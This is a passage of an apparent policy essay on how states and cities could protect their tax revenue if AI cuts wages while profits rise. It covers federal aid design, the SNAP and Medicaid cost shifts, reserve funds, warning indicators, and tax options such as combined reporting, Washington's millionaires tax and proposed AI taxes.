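States with few residents received more federal pandemic aid per person, largely because they have as many senators as large states. *Was Pandemic Fiscal Relief Effective Fiscal Stimulus?* (Clemens, Hoxie and Veuger, 2022) used this difference to estimate that, through September 2021, the federal government spent $855,000 for each year of state or local government employment the aid preserved. A later version, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *How effective was pandemic aid?* (2025), estimated the cost at $603,000 through December 2022 and ruled out costs below $220,400. Neither version found a clear effect on the wider economy.

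By comparison, studies of the 2009 aid estimated that each year of employment cost $26,000 to $202,000, according to VoxEU. Clemens and his coauthors suggest that the resilience of tax revenue may explain much of the difference. A city that hasn't lost revenue has few layoffs to cancel, so more aid saves few jobs.

The aid was meant to do more than support jobs. States that received $1,000 more per resident had about 26 fewer deaths from Covid-19 for every 100,000 people, according to NBER's *Federal Fiscal Aid to State and Local Governments and COVID-19 Mortality*, though this is a correlation. That is about $3.8 million for each death avoided, well below the roughly $13 million that federal agencies typically use to value a life saved.

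The estimates strongly support tying aid to measured losses if output and profits rise while wages fall. A grant based on population would have given California billions of dollars during the recent stock market boom, while a city like Columbus might have received too little.

### Objections and replies

A grant that replaces lost revenue can reward a government for cutting taxes. If a state collects $10 billion from a 5 percent tax and lowers the rate to 4.5 percent, its revenue falls by $1 billion. A grant that replaced half the loss would pay the state $500 million for the tax cut. Basing the grant on declines in the tax base instead of revenue solves this, because the base hasn't changed. Canada's stabilization program removes the effect of tax changes for the same reason.

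Equalization also reduces the reward for attracting new business. If a data center raised the small city's tax base by $4,000 a resident, the city would collect another $80 a resident in tax and lose $80 a resident of its grant. A program that closed only 80 percent of the gap would let the city keep $16 a resident, which might still be too little to persuade residents to accept the noise and the power lines.

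Critics argue that aid rewards bad management and discourages saving, since a state that expects a rescue has less reason to build a rainy day fund. They have a point, though the Congressional Research Service notes that states tend to save too little in good years anyway, partly because voters want surpluses returned as tax cuts. An insurer would address the critics' concern by making the government receiving aid bear the first part of any loss and a share of the rest. Basing the aid formula on regional wages would also make it hard to manipulate, because officials have far less influence over those wages than over their own spending.

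Slow data are easier to fix. Employers report their payrolls every quarter for unemployment insurance, and these records cover nearly all jobs. The federal government could base grants on early estimates and correct the amounts a year later. Without such a correction, old data can do harm, as when Mainz received no equalization grants after its vaccine windfall had ended.

The hardest objection to insuring governments against decoupling is that the losses might never end, and insurance works best for temporary losses. A permanent grant based on lost wages would keep paying rich cities because they were once richer, and would give them little reason to adjust their budgets. A grant that ended after a year would force them to make sudden cuts.

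One compromise is to shrink the insurance grant on a fixed schedule. In the example where every tax base falls by $4,000, the city could bear the first $16 of lost revenue per resident, or 2 percent of its old tax revenue. The grant would cover a declining share of the other $64.

| Per resident | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost tax revenue | $80 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
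| Share of the loss above $16 covered | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Insurance grant | $48 | $32 | $16 | $0 |
| Left for the city to cover | $32 | $48 | $64 | $80 |

The city would have three years to raise taxes or shrink its staff through retirements. It would keep its equalization grant of $200 a resident because it would still be poorer than average. Any increase in that grant would have to be subtracted from the insurance grant, so that the city was not compensated twice for a purely local loss.

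### How the 2025 law shifts costs to the states

Federal policy has recently moved in the opposite direction. Until now, the federal government has paid the full cost of benefits under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income people buy food. When a local economy weakened and more people qualified, the extra benefits cost the state nothing.

From October 2027, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act will require states with SNAP payment error rates above 6 percent to cover 5, 10 or 15 percent of benefits, according to Koons (2026), in *Iowa one of nine states that won’t have to match portion*. The American Public Human Services Association, which represents state agencies, calculated from 2025 error rates that ten states would avoid the charge in the first year and seven with very high error rates would get a delay. The other 36 states and territories might have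 to pay. The law also raised the states' share of administrative costs from 50 to 75 percent in October 2026.

Suppose a state distributes $2 billion of SNAP benefits a year and has to pay 10 percent, or $200 million. If AI displaced enough workers to raise benefits by a fifth, the state would owe another $40 million just as its tax revenue was falling. The state could also move into a different cost-share bracket by chance, because states estimate their error rates from a sample of cases. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) found that states' bills will vary considerably from year to year by chance alone.

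A state that can't or won't pay the SNAP costs Congress is shifting to it would have to end its program, according to *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress’ SNAP Cost Shift Approaches* (2026) by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the change. The center counted about 100 bills in 35 states in 2026 responding to the federal law's SNAP provisions.

On December 6, 2026, leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees released a bipartisan farm bill that would postpone the charge until fiscal 2030, according to *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (Higham, 2026). The bill has not yet passed.

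The law's Medicaid changes are larger. Many states raise part of their share of Medicaid's cost by taxing hospitals, then use the money to pay the hospitals more through Medicaid. If a state with a 50 percent match collects $100 million and spends it on higher payments, the federal government adds another $100 million. Starting in fiscal 2028, the law gradually lowers the cap on most of these taxes from 6 percent of providers' revenue to 3.5 percent in states that have expanded Medicaid. Those states will have to find the money elsewhere or pay hospitals less.

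The law also requires most adults covered by the expansion to show that they work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, generally from January 2027. An analyst who lost a job to AI and couldn't find another might lose Medicaid coverage too. The state would save its 10 percent of the cost and the federal government its 90 percent, but public hospitals would probably treat some of these patients without payment. Where a city or county runs the hospital, part of the cost would move from the federal government to a local budget already losing tax revenue.

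## Preparing in advance: reserves, warning signs and changes to the tax mix

Congress has not created a grant to replace the revenue that states and cities would lose if wages fell while output and profits rose, so for now they have to prepare with their own reserves and taxes. They can spend reserves within weeks, but a new tax may take years to raise any money.

### How large a reserve a city needs

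A rainy day fund is money that a government saves in good years to cover revenue losses in bad ones. The New York City Comptroller's *Strengthening the City’s Rainy Day Fund* recommends that the city hold 16 percent of a year's tax revenue, or about $13.5 billion.

For each of the two recessions of the 2000s, the comptroller's office derived that figure by adding up how far tax revenue fell below its trend each year. The cumulative shortfall averaged about 10 percent of one year's tax revenue by the end of the second year and about 16 percent by the time revenue had fully recovered. The 16 percent built up over several years, as it would with yearly shortfalls of 4, 6, 4 and 2 percent, and revenue never fell by that much in a single year. The Citizens Budget Commission, a local watchdog group, used a different method and arrived at 17.2 percent.

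This figure is based on only two recessions, and other governments would need to calculate their own. Property tax steadies New York's revenue, so a city that relies on it more heavily could hold a smaller reserve. California's state government would need a much larger one, because income tax supplies almost half of its tax revenue. Another downturn that cut income tax revenue by 30 percent for three years would cost the state about 41 percent of a year's total tax revenue.

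New York City expected to have $7.2 billion in reserves at the end of fiscal 2026, or 8.5 percent of its tax revenue, according to the New York City Comptroller. That figure overstates the city's reserves because about $5.2 billion of it is in a trust for retired workers' health care, for which the city has $101.6 billion of unfunded promises. The rainy day fund held only about $2 billion, or 2.3 percent of tax revenue.

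In November 2026, New York City voters approved a lower target, according to New York Amsterdam News' *NYC voters approve all 5 ballot proposals from City Hall* (2026). The city now aims for at least 12 percent of the previous year's tax revenue, about $10 billion. Other reserves count toward the target, and the city can skip deposits in hard times, according to NYC Votes' *2026 Ballot Proposals* (2026). A former president of the Citizens Budget Commission argues in Vital City that the measure changes little, because it requires no regular deposits and the mayor's budget office still writes the formula.

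### Why reserves can't cover a lasting loss

The next table tracks a fund that starts at 16 percent of a year's tax revenue. In the temporary case, revenue falls and recovers as in the example above. In the lasting case, the city's revenue is 5 percent short every year. The city either covers the whole loss from the fund or gradually closes the gap with spending cuts and tax increases, by one percentage point in the first year, two in the second and so on.

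| Year | Temporary loss | Fund left | Lasting loss | Fund left if it covers the whole loss | Fund left if the city closes the gap gradually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 12% | 5% | 11% | 12% |
| 2 | 6% | 6% | 5% | 6% | 9% |
| 3 | 4% | 2% | 5% | 1% | 7% |
| 4 | 2% | 0% | 5% | 0%, with a 4% gap | 6% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0%, with a 5% gap | 6% |

The fund covers the temporary loss exactly. It covers the lasting loss for a little over three years, after which the city has to close a gap of 4 percent of its revenue almost at once. A city that starts adjusting in the first year avoids that sudden gap and still has more than a third of its fund left when it finishes adjusting.

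A budget office rarely knows at first whether a revenue loss is temporary or lasting. Closing a small part of the gap immediately is a reasonable precaution, because it has little effect on residents if revenue recovers and helps them avoid a sudden cut if it doesn't.

New York's full $13.5 billion would roughly match the $14 billion that the city loses through fiscal 2030 in the comptroller's AI Shockwave scenario. But revenue that year would still be $4.5 billion below the baseline, so the fund would run out before revenue returned to the baseline.

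### When to save and when to spend

Governments tend to spend windfalls unless a rule stops them. The comptroller's office proposes a yearly deposit with two parts until the fund reaches its target:

deposit = 20% of growth in all taxes above 3% + 40% of growth in non-property taxes above their six-year average

Suppose New York collects $84.4 billion in taxes, including $45 billion from taxes other than property tax. If all taxes grow by 6 percent, the first part of the formula comes to about $510 million. If the non-property taxes grow by 8 percent after averaging 5 percent, the second part comes to $540 million. Together they add about $1 billion a year, so the city would need six years to raise its reserves from $7.2 billion to $13.5 billion, and longer in practice because the target grows with revenue. The formula suits a stock market boom because it saves part of the extra income tax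 before the city can commit it to permanent programs.

The proposed withdrawal rule suits decoupling much less well. Except after a catastrophe, the city could draw on the fund only after employment had fallen for two consecutive quarters, and would have to stop once employment grew again. In the comptroller's Job Replacement scenario, private employment starts growing again in 2027 but the revenue shortfall keeps widening until 2030, so the rule would probably block withdrawals just as the city began to need them.

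Mason, an economist at John Jay College, objects to such triggers for other reasons in *The Case Against Hard Rules for City Reserve Funds*. Early figures for 2025 showed that New York had gained 50,000 jobs, but later revisions erased the gain. Employment can also be a poor guide to revenue. New York lost relatively few jobs in the 2007–09 recession, yet average home prices were lower in 2017 than in 2007. Mason adds that a city can make up a skipped reserve deposit the next year but can't make up for a year of closed libraries.

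Mason thinks officials are as likely to use reserves too little as too much, and notes that New York State left its two rainy day accounts untouched in both recessions of the 2000s. But in February 2026 New York City's mayor proposed taking $980 million, about half of the city's rainy day fund, to close a budget gap while the economy was growing. The mayor later dropped the idea. A rule that limits how fast the city can spend its fund, and requires a plan for closing the rest of the gap, would guard against spending too little or too much better than a rule tied to employment. The comptroller's proposal already includes a yearly limit of 5 percent of tax revenue.

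### Which figures move first

A city that wants to adjust early needs figures that change before its revenue does. The timings below are approximate and vary with each state's filing rules.

| Indicator | When it responds to lost office jobs | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Job postings and hiring for office work | Often months before layoffs | Interest rates, earlier overhiring |
| Income tax withholding | With the first missing paycheck; tax officials see it within weeks | Stock pay, bonuses, a shifted payday |
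| Taxable sales | Within a few months, with a further drop when unemployment benefits end | Inflation, new taxes |
| Home sales | Within several months, usually before prices fall | Mortgage rates |
| Assessment appeals | After a year or more, when owners receive valuations they think are too high | Interest rates, remote work |

Distinguishing decoupling from a recession requires a combination of indicators. Withholding and companies' tax payments usually weaken together in a recession, whereas under decoupling, withholding on ordinary pay would weaken while payments from companies and business partners held up. Forecasters should compare each figure with its trend as well as with the previous year, because a slow loss like the one in the Columbus example never shows up as a yearly fall.

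Early indicators can worsen while current revenue is still strong. In November 2025, Washington State's forecasters lowered their revenue forecast for 2027–29 because of fewer housing permits, lower employment and slower growth in personal income, according to the Washington Office of Financial Management's *Projected state revenue through 2029 down by $66 million from September forecast*. But they slightly raised their forecast for the current budget, partly because recent collections had been strong.

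### Maryland's AI tracker

The Comptroller of Maryland has begun to publish a quarterly *Maryland AI Economic Impact Tracker* (2026), which covers AI hiring, projected job losses and how businesses use AI. In the third quarter of 2026, 1.5 percent of job postings in Maryland required technical AI skills, up from 0.6 percent a year earlier. Howard County, between Baltimore and Washington, had the highest share at 3.1 percent.

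These postings measure jobs that AI creates. For jobs lost, the tracker uses projections by researchers at Tufts University and a national count of announced layoffs by the outplacement firm Challenger. Employers cited AI in 120,136 of the job cuts they announced from January to September 2026, or 21 percent of the total. The count depends on the reasons employers choose to give and excludes people they never hired.

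The tracker's October edition has no section on tax receipts, although one of the tracker's purposes is to warn of damage to state revenue. The comptroller's office plans to publish research on revenue from 2027, but it could do more right away because it collects Maryland's income and sales taxes and has figures that outside researchers lack. It could publish monthly withholding by industry, with stock pay shown separately, so that readers could see whether payrolls in law or software were falling behind. It could also estimate the revenue that would be lost if projected wage losses occurred. At tax rates of about 5 percent for the state and 3 percent for its counties, each $1 billion of lost wages would cost the state about $50 million a year and the counties about $30 million.

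### Four tests for a tax change

If a loss of revenue lasts, a government has to spend less or find other revenue. To help when wages fall and profits rise, a tax should bring in more as profits grow, fall on people or companies that can't easily leave, and produce fairly steady revenue. The government must also have the legal power to levy it.

| Change | Does revenue rise with profits? | Can the payer move? | How volatile is it? | Who can levy it? |
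|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales tax on more services | Only if owners spend more locally | Consumers rarely do | Low | Most states; cities need the state's permission |
| Combined reporting of corporate groups | Yes | Hard to avoid if the state counts only sales | High | States with a corporate income tax |
| Surtax on high incomes | Yes, if it covers dividends and gains | Yes, or owners can delay selling | Very high | Most states; few cities |
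| Land tax | Only where profits raise land prices | No | Moderate; low if the total is fixed | Depends on the state's constitution |
| Sales tax on consumers' AI services | Only if consumers spend more on AI | Consumers rarely do | Uncertain | Most states, within federal limits |
| Tax on robots or computing equipment | Only if companies buy more equipment | Often | High | States, and localities that tax equipment |

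None of these options meets every test. The best choice for a state or local government depends on where its losses come from and how volatile its revenue already is. California, which already relies heavily on capital gains, would have steadier revenue if it taxed services. A state that taxes only wages and retail sales might accept some volatility in order to collect revenue from profits.

Taxing more services would make sales tax revenue steadier because households cut spending on services less than on goods they can postpone buying. In the earlier example, the household that lost a $150,000 salary eventually cut its spending on durable goods by 60 percent but its untaxed purchases by only 20 percent. The untaxed purchases include rent and groceries, which few states would want to tax, but also services such as haircuts, streaming and accounting.

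### Combined reporting

Combined reporting treats a group of related companies as one business. Suppose a group earns a profit of $100 million nationwide and makes 5 percent of its sales in a state with a 7 percent corporate tax. Its subsidiary there earns $5 million before paying $4 million in royalties to a sister company elsewhere. If the state taxes the subsidiary alone, it taxes the remaining $1 million and collects $70,000. Under combined reporting, it taxes 5 percent of the whole group's profit, or $5 million, and collects $350,000.

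The group can't lower that bill by moving its offices or software rights to another subsidiary, as long as the combined return includes that subsidiary. States could lawfully include foreign subsidiaries, since the Supreme Court upheld worldwide combined reporting in 1983 and 1994, but companies and foreign governments have long opposed it.

Combined reporting can also reduce a state's revenue. If another part of the same group lost $60 million building AI data centers, the group's profit would be $40 million and the state would collect $140,000. A state should estimate the effect from actual tax returns before it counts on any gain.

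### Washington's tax on high incomes

Washington State had no broad income tax until March 2026, when Governor Bob Ferguson signed a 9.9 percent tax on income above $1 million. The tax starts in January 2028, and the first payments are due in 2029. A government that passed such a tax only after a crisis began could therefore wait three years for the money, about as long as the 16 percent fund lasted against a 5 percent loss.

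Opponents of Washington's millionaires tax put a repeal, Initiative 645, on the November 2026 ballot. OPB's *Washington voters likely to keep 'millionaires tax' after election night returns* (2026) reported that 58.1 percent of the votes counted on election night were for keeping the tax. The repeal's backers soon conceded, according to *Washington 'Millionaires Tax' is Upheld as Initiative 645 Fails* (Bramwell, 2026). Voters had rejected income and corporate taxes ten times in the previous century.

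The courts could still strike down the tax. Voters approved an income tax in 1932, but the state supreme court overturned it, and precedent since 1933 has held that the state constitution doesn't allow one. OPB expects the current lawsuit to reach that court within a year or so.

How well the tax would respond to decoupling depends on what counts as income, and news reports differ on this. OPB's *With tax receipts flat, budget hurdles remain for Washington state leaders* (2026) describes a tax on wage income, whereas Bramwell's *Voters Upheld Washington 'Millionaires Tax.' Will Courts Do the Same?* (2026) refers to household income. For a household with $600,000 in wages and $900,000 in dividends, a tax on all income would raise $49,500, but a tax on wages alone would raise nothing. Forecasters should use the definition in the law, because the wrong one could reverse their conclusion.

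The revenue is hard to predict. In June 2026, the state expected the tax to raise $2.7 billion for the 2027–29 budget. By September, its chief forecaster expected $3.5 billion, and $9.4 billion over the following two years. The Washington Policy Center's *Washington's budget outlook darkens with latest revenue forecast* calculates that the state will have about $2 billion more in 2027–29 than it needs to maintain current spending, but only if the tax survives. Without the expected $3.5 billion, the state would be about $1.5 billion short.

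The same think tank, which favors free markets, reports that Washington's unemployment rate has reached 5.2 percent, the second highest in the country, and that a one-time surge in capital gains tax revenue added about $1.28 billion to the current budget. As in California, asset income has supported revenue through a weak job market.

High earners can also move or delay selling their shares. A household with $5 million of taxable income would owe $396,000 a year. Makings (2026) found that capital gains reported by high earners fell more in Washington than in other states in 2023, soon after the state began taxing large gains. This is consistent with high earners moving away, but one year of data isn't enough to tell whether people left, delayed sales, or a few very wealthy people had smaller gains that year.

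Cities usually can't copy Washington. New York City, for example, generally needs the state's approval to raise any tax rate except the property tax rate. The Fiscal Policy Institute (2026) calculates that the city's own-source revenue fell from 6.5 percent of its economic output in fiscal 2020 to a projected 5.4 percent in fiscal 2027. New York State's revenue kept pace with its economy, which the institute attributes to higher state taxes on top earners and corporations.

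### Taxing land

Owners can't move land to avoid a tax, as they can with money, and taxing land doesn't discourage construction. A land tax would capture some AI profits where newly rich shareholders compete for homes, as around San Francisco. It would capture very little in a city whose office workers had lost their jobs to software owned elsewhere. It also wouldn't raise much from data centers, because most of their value is in the servers.

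Land values also swing more than house prices. Suppose a $500,000 property has a building that would cost $300,000 to replace and land worth $200,000. If the property's price falls by 10 percent and building costs don't change, the land's value falls by the whole $50,000, or 25 percent. A city could avoid the revenue loss by fixing the total it collects, as with other levy-based taxes.

Many state constitutions require uniform taxation of property, which may prevent a city from taxing land more heavily than buildings. Pennsylvania has long allowed some of its cities to do so.

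### The case for shifting taxes away from labor

In *The future of tax policy* (Brookings, 2026), economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that governments will have to rely more on taxing consumption if AI reduces the demand for human work. They also favor taxing economic rents, which are returns above what an owner needs to make an investment worthwhile. Their examples include the value of unimproved land, rights to radio frequencies and the profits of AI monopolies. A tax on rents doesn't change an owner's best decision, because the investment is still worthwhile.

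They support taxes on AI services that consumers buy, including a charge on each token, the small unit of text that an AI model reads or writes. They oppose taxing robots or computing power for now, because companies use these to produce other things. If AI systems someday ran companies and reinvested nearly everything they earned, little profit or human consumption might be left to tax, and governments might have to tax the resources those systems accumulated.

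The strongest objection to consumption taxes is that they also fall on people who have lost their jobs. In the earlier example, the household without work or benefits had no wages for the state to tax but still paid $152 a month in sales tax. Korinek and Lockwood answer that governments can offset this through benefits, or can tax each household's spending, calculated as income minus savings, at graduated rates. A state could provide the benefits as refundable credits, but measuring every household's savings would be difficult without federal help.

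Sales tax would also protect Ohio less than California, because much of the owners' extra spending would happen outside Ohio.

### The case for states acting first

Girard Miller, a retired public finance professional and columnist, argues that states and cities shouldn't wait for Congress, because they will pay early for retraining and other help for displaced workers, and current federal leaders are unlikely to raise taxes on technology companies. In *The Inevitability of Robo-Taxes* (2026), he counted 33 months from March 2026 in which states could act first.

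Miller would first end exemptions for AI and robots in existing taxes, including sales tax exemptions for business purchases. States could also tax robotaxi fares and the advertising that pays for free AI services. Assessors could value a plant by the labor costs it saves as well as by what it cost to build. Miller suggests that new state taxes on AI expire after about five years unless lawmakers renew them. Alternatively, a federal tax whose revenue the states share could replace them.

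The strongest objection is that many rich people and their businesses would move to places with lower taxes. Miller concedes this, at least for taxes on wealth and investment income. The objection is much weaker for a tax based on where customers are. A robotaxi has to drive where its passengers live, so its owner can't avoid a fare tax by moving the head office. But a data center owner can choose another state before building, and Miller's valuation method would give the owner a reason to do so. The method would also require assessors to estimate how many workers a company would otherwise have hired.

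Taxes aimed only at AI also face legal risks. The federal Internet Tax Freedom Act bars states from taxing electronic commerce more heavily than similar offline business, so a court might strike down a tax on AI bookkeeping that exempted human bookkeepers. A sales tax on all bookkeeping would be safer and would still raise money if AI displaced few people.

### The case against AI taxes

In the Tax Foundation paper *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu argues that governments shouldn't design taxes around an extreme scenario. Unemployment was 4.4 percent at the time of writing, and the evidence that AI had caused the slowdown in hiring for entry-level office jobs was weak. If AI raises productivity, it should also raise revenue. Muresianu argues that taxes meant to slow AI would make the country poorer, just as taxes on railroads would have in the 19th century.

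Muresianu also rejects the claim that the tax code favors automation. Companies can deduct wages immediately but have often had to spread deductions for equipment over several years. Muresianu sees no need for a new tax on AI profits because the corporate income tax already covers them, and would instead make it easier for companies to deduct the cost of training. Muresianu would also change unemployment insurance so that employers who lay off workers don't face higher tax rates, because the prospect of higher rates can make employers reluctant to hire.

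The comparison of deductions leaves out payroll tax. An employer owes about $4,600 in federal payroll tax on a $60,000 bookkeeper and none on the software that replaces the bookkeeper. Since the 2025 tax law, companies can also deduct most equipment immediately, which removes much of equipment's old tax disadvantage relative to wages.

The argument about corporate tax is stronger for the federal government than for the states. Congress can tax an American AI company's profit wherever its customers are, but a state can tax only part of that profit and most cities cannot tax it at all. A state that accepts Muresianu's argument against a special AI tax may still need combined reporting to collect its existing corporate tax.

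Muresianu lists Korinek and Lockwood as supporters of robot taxes, but in the Brookings article they oppose taxing the machines themselves in the near term. All three want governments to rely more on consumption taxes and avoid penalizing business investment. Miller disagrees and would end the sales tax exemption for business purchases, which would tax AI as a tool of production. If a state's law firms and consultancies replace staff with software, the state may collect nothing from the change unless that exemption ends. Extending sales tax to the firms' services would raise money from their clients without taxing the software twice, though lawyers and accountants would probably fight it harder than AI companies would.
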